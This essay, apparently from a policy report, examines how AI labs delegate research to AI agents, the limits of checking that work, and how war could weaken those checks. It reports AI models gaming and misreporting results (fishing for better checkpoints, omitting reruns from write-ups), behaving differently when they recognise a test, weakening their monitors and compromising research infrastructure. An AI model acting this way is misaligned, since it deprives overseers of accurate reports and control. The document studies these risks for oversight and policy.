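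METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has already had some of this access. It spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

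Outside reviewers can still disagree with a company's assessment of its own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Google DeepMind reports less automation. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, the company's summary of tests on its Gemini 4 Argon model lists the thresholds for automating AI research and for accelerating it as not reached. Each company defines its own thresholds, so these statements don't show which company delegates the most research to AI.

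### Can AI finish a whole research project?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave them 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, with no internet access.

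On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement over the starting point. The figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch accounted for the method's slowing of training and excluded gains made outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups overstated the results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Transcripts show that both had identified this problem and continued anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

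Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will, on average, be about 3 points too high. A reader who sees only that run will think the method works, even though averaging all ten would show no improvement.

Newer models did better, though they probably knew about SDPO from their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention the method in its write-up. These results come from a single research problem, so they are better evidence of how AI research can mislead than of how often it does.

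Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and their colleagues tested AI agents on less clearly defined research. In July 2026 they reported giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. Their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that earlier tests were limited to narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

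虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news report, describes AI agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing for each of two research questions. One was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the agents' work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both projects. The agents had settled on a hypothesis too early, did not backtrack when their method failed, and reviewed their own papers too leniently. They also left much of their time and computing unused.

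The graders may have favoured their own approaches, and two projects are a very small sample. Some researchers also think that tighter controls on the agents would fix part of the problem. These agents caught their own fabrications and did not game their results. Epoch had given its models a score to beat, which may have encouraged gaming, but the two tests also used different models.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a similar limit in August. None of the models it tested produced a fundamentally new method, and they differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results.

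### Why some results are cheap to verify

A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language, and a computer program can check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one, but reading a theorem's statement takes much less time than checking its proof. In October OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that formal checking can catch.

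Faster code is also easy to verify. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A reviewer can check such a result by running the old and new programs, comparing their output and timing them.

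There is no such test for a claim that a model is safe or aligned. Reviewers can ask a model thousands of questions, but its answers show only how it behaves in those situations, and a capable model can often recognise a test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos model. Measurements inside the model showed signs that it was treating the situation as a test in 29 per cent of transcripts, although it said so in only about 1 per cent. When researchers suppressed those signs, misbehaviour increased modestly, which suggests the ordinary test results were somewhat too favourable.

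Lermen argues that automation will therefore speed up research on capabilities (what models can do) more than research on alignment. If AI does the work ten times faster but checking takes as long as before, a project with 90 hours of work and 10 of checking shrinks from 100 hours to 19, while one with 10 hours of work and 90 of checking shrinks only to 91. Skipping the checks would cut the second project to one hour, so skipping them saves the most time on the projects that need the most checking.

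In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this pressure to grow, because computers keep making work cheaper while human time limits how much can be checked. A company may gain by using unverified results while others bear much of the risk.

### A silent fault in a safety test

An invented example shows how an error could go unnoticed in an evaluation. A company asks a new model 1,000 dangerous questions, and a second model grades the answers. Because of a programming mistake, the grader receives only the first 200 words of each answer. In 50 cases the model begins with a warning and gives dangerous instructions after the cutoff, so the grader passes them. The company records a failure rate of zero when the true rate is 5 per cent.

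Nothing crashes, and the result is the one everyone hoped for. If the company then uses the test to choose between training methods, it may choose methods that move the dangerous material further down the answer. The fault would affect each later model, and the scores would still look excellent.

Staff could find the mistake in minutes by giving the grader a few long answers they know are dangerous and checking whether it fails them. Ordinary use might not reveal the mistake for months, just as one month of blood tests did not reveal the hepatitis virus in the yellow fever vaccine.

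### More output than people can read

Lermen calculates that 10,000 automated researchers, each writing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would read about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of the output. If computing power continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, that share would fall to about one millionth after four years.

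The calculation assumes that the agents run almost constantly at high speed. It also overstates the problem, because nobody needs to read every token. If agents condensed each 10,000 tokens of work into one token of report, the thousand people could read all the reports. But Epoch's reviewers could not rely on the write-ups alone, because the write-ups omitted or barely mentioned the reruns that inflated the results.

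In October, OpenAI's agents already ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent two hours a day reviewing that work would have only about two and a half minutes for each hour of it.

Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. If one flagged transcript in 1,000 contained serious misconduct and reviewers chose 50 at random, they would find a case about every 20 weeks. Ranking should help a great deal, but reviewers then depend on it to put the worst cases near the top. A separate system checks actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. That rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the system is too lenient, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many harmful actions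 it missed.

Lermen also expects reviewers to grow complacent after the first few rounds of good results, as people do with other reliable machines. Complacency is harder to avoid when checking one result properly takes days.

### Can AI do the checking?

AI can read as fast as other AI writes, so it is an obvious choice for checking the work, and developers already use it this way. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observed in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* that people increasingly also use AI to write the tests and check the code.

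AI checkers are most useful when a person can confirm what they find. If a model reports that line 212 of a program cuts off long answers, an engineer can look at that line, but confirming a report that the program has no faults may take as long as checking it without the model's help.

The reply also depends on whether the checker makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Like missile interceptors of the same design, AI checkers can share a fault, and adding more of them then helps little. Suppose 10 per cent of results are faulty, and each checker misses one fault in ten. Three independent checkers would let through faults in only 0.01 per cent of all results. If half of the faults come from a blind spot that all the models share, three checkers would still let through faults in about 5 per cent of all results. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking AI can create this kind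 of false confidence. The Navy's station at Newport made the same mistake when it checked a torpedo's depth with a recorder that shared the torpedo's flaw.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of AI-written papers, concludes that the automated reviewer it used "cannot be trusted in isolation". Automated reviewers will probably become more capable, but that won't necessarily make them honest. Lermen points out that one goal of alignment research is to build a reliable, aligned overseer, so developers cannot assume they already have one to judge that research.

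Developers can get some evidence of how well a checker works by planting faults for it to find. If it finds all of 100 planted faults, developers can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 3 per cent of faults of that kind. This test provides little evidence about faults that nobody thought to plant, or about a checker that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The last possibility deserves attention because developers have reported AI agents weakening the systems that monitor them.

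### What safeguards have researchers proposed?

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes four safeguards, which grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from companies, universities and policy organisations. One is that by the time AI agents automate most of a developer's research and engineering, its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and establishes that they are safe. Another is that the developer should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

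Clymer and colleagues set a higher threshold for two further safeguards. An agent would cross it if it could improve AI to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with limited computing power and help from only a handful of people. Before an agent crosses that threshold, they say, the company should be ready to tell its government quickly about any catastrophic risk that emerges, and should have enough security to stop people or AI systems from stealing its most important software.

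Under the proposal, developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a "compelling justification" for trusting it. An AI could still search for faults, but a company would need strong evidence that the AI can be trusted before treating a report of no faults as proof of safety.

Clymer and colleagues also give a rough test of when agents automate most research. A company has reached that point if giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. In its November survey, OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent. The question was hypothetical and didn't quite match the test, but the answer suggests that OpenAI may be close to that point. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that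 most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop work when it finds a problem. On 20 July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, which it later restored with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model further, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for this kind of training fell by 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models, so most of the work moved to them. Unless the rules for checking cover those other models, a company can restrict its most capable system and still do nearly as much unchecked research.

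## How would a war change the delegation of AI research?

In July 2026, almost five months into the United States' war with Iran, OpenAI paused some of its training because its agents had compromised its research systems. Anthropic handed much more of its research to Claude during the war, but commercial competition is enough to explain that. Iran has no AI developer that could overtake an American one, so the war gave neither company much reason to check its research less.

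A war between the United States and China would be different because both countries have leading AI developers, and both governments might believe that faster research would help them win. There has never been such a war, so a forecast has to rely on older technologies, models, and how governments treat AI companies now.

### How AI research compares with the earlier cases

The table compares five earlier cases with two kinds of AI research. Capability research tries to make models faster or more capable, while safety research tries to make them safe and to find out whether they are. The last two rows are judgments about typical projects.

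| Case | Time until feedback | Were faults visible? | Could people undo the damage? | Who tested it? | Who bore the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever vaccine, 1942 | Two to five months | Seldom, as most infections caused no jaundice | Not for soldiers already infected | Its maker | Soldiers |
| Mark 14 torpedo | Seconds | Crews saw failures but not their causes | Workshops could repair torpedoes, but missed targets had escaped | The bureau that designed it | Submarine crews |
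| Proximity fuze | Seconds | Yes | Inspectors could reject a bad lot | The group that designed it | Ships' crews |
| Patriot, 2003 | Most crews never saw a mistake | Only after a shootdown | No | Army testers, whose warnings had little effect | Friendly aircrew |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Years, until the strike | Only to someone who looked at recent pictures | No | Reviewers who relied on an old label | Civilians |
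| AI capability research | Minutes to days | Usually | Usually, by going back to an earlier version | The developer, though outsiders could repeat the test | Mainly the developer |
| AI safety research | Months, or never | Often not | Only before people or later models depend on the result | Mainly the developer, partly using its own AI | Users and the public |

Capability research resembles the work on the proximity fuze, because many of its results are quick to check. Safety research is more like the work on the yellow fever vaccine, because a mistaken finding that a model is safe can go unnoticed for months.

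Independent testing alone does not distinguish the good cases from the bad. The fuze's designers tested their own work well because they saw failures at once and their director held them responsible for what happened in battle. A company that overrates its model's safety does not discover its mistake as quickly, and much of the harm would fall on other people.

War increases the demand for fast results but does not make slow-to-appear faults show up any sooner. Wartime experience would therefore correct mistakes in capability research much better than mistakes in safety research, which tend to take longer to appear.

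### Where the comparison breaks down

The armed forces could refuse a vaccine or a rifle when it was delivered to them, but AI research takes place inside a company before there is anything to deliver. The law that requires operational tests of major weapons does not cover how a company uses AI in its own laboratories, so no official would have to waive it in a war. A research manager could drop a check on the AI's work in an afternoon, and people outside the company might not find out.

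AI models can also carry out the next round of research, which no torpedo could do. A fault in one model, or in the tests used to select it, can pass to its successors. Suppose a new fault enters with probability q each time a company builds a model, and reviewers have a chance r of clearing out any inherited faults beforehand. In the long run, the share of models with a fault is

q/(1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))

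If q is 10 per cent and r is 50 per cent, about 18 per cent of models will have a fault. If haste reduces r to 10 per cent, the share rises to 53 per cent, even though new faults are no more common.

Unlike a torpedo, a capable model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. More testing of the same kind would not solve this problem.

Nobody can now find out how many pyridostigmine pills each soldier took in 1991, but an AI developer can store every experiment its agents run and every line they write. If it keeps those records, it can check hurried work later, as long as it has not already built too much on the results.

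### Reasons to expect lower standards

War makes delay more harmful, so even officials who reason correctly require less evidence before adopting a technology. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) make a similar argument about AI in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They argue that because people at war are short of time and resources, they will more often accept a poorly aligned AI system, and build it into military command, logistics or intelligence, if making it safe would reduce its performance, speed or autonomy.

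Kempkey and her co-authors attach strong caveats to their argument. They study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers. They call their claims about losing control of AI the most speculative part of the paper, and give no probabilities for them. The argument works only if making AI safe has drawbacks that outweigh armies' preference for reliable and predictable systems. It also assumes that smaller states and armed groups will get hold of very capable AI.

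Some of these doubts matter less for delegated research in a war between great powers. The leading developers already have the most capable systems. An army's preference for predictable equipment also has less influence in a laboratory, because no soldier has to rely on an experiment.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) examines eight kinds of barrier to military AI, including bureaucracy, testing and human oversight, with autonomous drones as the main example. Steckler concludes that a total war with an equal opponent would reduce "most—but not all" of them. Some technical problems would remain, and drones would still be difficult to build in large numbers and fit into a huge organisation. Steckler expects the barriers to stay high in peacetime or a limited war.

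Most of the barriers that would remain in a total war have little to do with AI research. A company can let its agents run more experiments without a drone factory or a new military doctrine, though it would still need chips and face the technical limits of its models.

A country fighting for survival will cut testing sharply, as Ukraine has. According to Steckler, testing and approving an unmanned system there used to take one to two years and now takes as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier explained why failures at the front did not worry him: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This rule is sensible for a cheap drone that visibly misses, but it offers no protection against a false research result that everyone believes.

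### A race with numbers

Rivalry could lower safety even if every developer understood the danger. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman show this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. One version makes these assumptions:

- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster.
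- Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ. No team knows its own skill or anyone else's when it chooses s.
- The team with the highest skill minus safety level wins, so safety slows a team down.
- Winning with a safe AI is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s. A team wins one race in n, so a little more safety is worth 1/n per unit to it. But each unit also lowers its chance of winning by 1/μ, and losing to a safe rival instead of having the same chance of a safe win costs it es. No team gains by changing its choice when these balance, which gives

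s = μ/(ne)

up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster, 1 − s, for two teams. The values of e and μ are invented. In peace, each team considers a rival's safe victory half as good as its own. In war, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

| How much cutting safety helps a team win | Peace (e = 0.5) | War (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A lot (μ = 0.8) | 20% | 60% |
| Half as much (μ = 1.6) | 0% | 20% |
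| Less still (μ = 2) | 0% | 0% |

War triples the danger in the top row but doesn't change it in the bottom row. A forecast therefore depends heavily on how much time a developer saves by cutting safety, which nobody has measured well.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows its lead is small has to cut back on safety to keep it. Wartime secrecy could therefore reduce the danger, but it could also increase the danger if governments overestimate a rival's progress because they cannot see it.

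The model is too optimistic about delegated research because, in it, teams know how safe their own AI is. A team that relies on a faulty test may believe it has chosen a safety level of 0.8 when the true level is 0.4. The model is also too pessimistic in one way, because it has a single winner and a single decision, while real developers can slow down after a warning, as OpenAI did.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

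Soldiers often refuse equipment they do not trust. Steckler reports that during the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Autonomous systems were increasingly available in 2025, but Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots that year because people still flew better.

Such caution gives developers a reason to make their models reliable, but it applies to finished products. The captain could judge whether an update seemed ready without knowing how anyone had checked the research behind it. If a mistake in that research makes a model look more reliable than it is, a cautious buyer may prefer that model.

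Some safety work also improves the product. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger without such training. A developer would have no reason to give up methods like this in a war. But repeating an experiment or reading an agent's records does not improve the product right away, so managers would find those checks easier to cut.

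War could also reduce the amount of AI research. It could cut off chips from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced ones, or interrupt the steady supply of power that data centres need. Governments might draft researchers or send foreign ones home. How carefully research is checked would depend on whether computing power or staff fell further. If a company loses half its computing power and a fifth of its staff, it runs half as many experiments and its reviewers have 60 per cent more time for each. If it loses only staff, the remaining reviewers have less time for each experiment, and AI would probably take over some of the missing people's work. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to replace people in this way in states that a long war has worn down.

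Scarcity has led to more careful testing in some cases and less testing in others. Doctors who had very little penicillin studied each patient carefully, while the US Navy, short of torpedoes, was reluctant to use them up in tests. Safety tests of AI use computing power, so a developer short of chips might likewise save them for training.

A government that took control of AI research could add checks by appointing testers who do not answer to the developers, as Congress did for weapons. It could also merge rival companies. In the race model's top row, three teams at war face a 73 per cent chance of disaster, which falls to 60 per cent if two of them merge and nothing else changes.

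The same government could also classify the research and shut out reviewers such as METR, much as secrecy kept submarine crews from finding the torpedo's faults before the war. State control would therefore help only if the government gave some critics access and listened to them.

### Would the threat of sabotage slow the race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter one another from reckless AI development. A state that seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI would threaten its rivals' security, so they would try to stop it, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from a sudden rush. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They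 apply it to delegated research in which AI improves itself with little human involvement.

The argument from deterrence is strongest before a war. Deterrence relies on a threat that neither side has carried out, and two countries at war may be attacking each other's data centres anyway. Rivals also have to be able to see the activity they want to deter, and a satellite photograph can show a large data centre but not how many of its experiments a person has checked.

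Fear of sabotage can also give developers a reason to hurry. Suppose rivals have a 10 per cent chance each month of disabling a project. If the project takes 12 months, it has a 28 per cent chance of finishing. If the developer skips enough checks to finish in six, the chance rises to 53 per cent. Deterrence would reduce delegation only if governments expected to lose the finished system too, or could agree on inspections that showed what each side was doing.

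### What can a government demand from a developer?

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some evidence of how much pressure a government can apply. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do.

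According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026 but gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" if it refused, a designation that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

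Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

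The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, denied it a fair hearing, and misused one of the two laws. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second law. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract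 dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the second law stands, and the California ruling bars the wider measures.

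The government had a lot of leverage, but not enough to make Anthropic give in. It also needed the company. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how agencies could use its new Mythos model.

Choosing a more compliant supplier may be easier than forcing a reluctant one. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Thayer (2026) presents the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, which the America First Policy Institute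 released the day after the California ruling. Thayer argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The dispute concerned how the military may use a finished model rather than how a company checks its research, so it is only indirect evidence about delegation. According to the California court's record, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for military operations, without supervision from Anthropic. This is a useful check on how the model behaves, but it doesn't cover how the company's agents did the research that produced it.

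The arguments about reliability may matter more for research. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges suggested at a hearing in May that AI's unpredictability, together with distrust of the supplier, could justify the designation. This supports the view that armies value predictability, but the government attributed the unpredictability partly to the limits the developer had set. In a larger war, officials could also call a company unpredictable for stopping training for two weeks to investigate a fault.

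### Predictions for a war between the United States and China

The predictions below are inferences from the historical cases and the arguments about AI. All but the last assume that the war lasts at least six months, that the leading developers keep working, and that both governments think AI research could affect the outcome.

Developers would first delegate more of the work that gives quick feedback, such as running experiments, watching training runs and speeding up code. Next they would let AI judge more of the results, because the time people need to read them would limit the pace of research. People would hold on longest to decisions about the largest training runs and about release, partly because governments would want a say in them. This prediction is wrong if AI takes over release decisions before it takes over most of the analysis of results.

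Developers would first drop the checks that take a lot of staff time and seldom find anything, such as repeating experiments that seem to have worked, planting faults to see whether reviewers find them, and reading agents' records. They would keep testing whether their models perform well, and would tighten security against spies. This prediction is wrong if the time people spend reviewing each experiment stays at its pre-war level for six months while the number of experiments grows.

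Outside reviewers would lose access to the research before internal ones, because governments would restrict who may see it. This prediction would be wrong if governments gave independent reviewers security clearances and the number of outside reviews held steady or rose.

Use in battle would expose many faults in navigation and target recognition but few in alignment, because soldiers can see a drone miss but can't tell whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Wartime experience would be a better safeguard than predicted here if user reports turned out to reveal more of the serious alignment faults than deliberate tests do.

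A severe chip shortage would reverse part of the decline in checking, because if computing power fell much faster than staff numbers, each person would have fewer experiments to check and should spend more time on each one. Less time per experiment would mean that haste or official pressure affects checking more than workload does.

In a limited war against a country without leading AI developers, companies would change how they check research done by AI no faster than in peacetime. This prediction would be wrong if companies in the country at war cut their review time per experiment noticeably more than developers in countries at peace.

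Outsiders could test most of these predictions only if companies measured review time both before and during the war. A government might forbid companies to publish the figures until the war ended, but if they kept the records, researchers could check the predictions afterwards.
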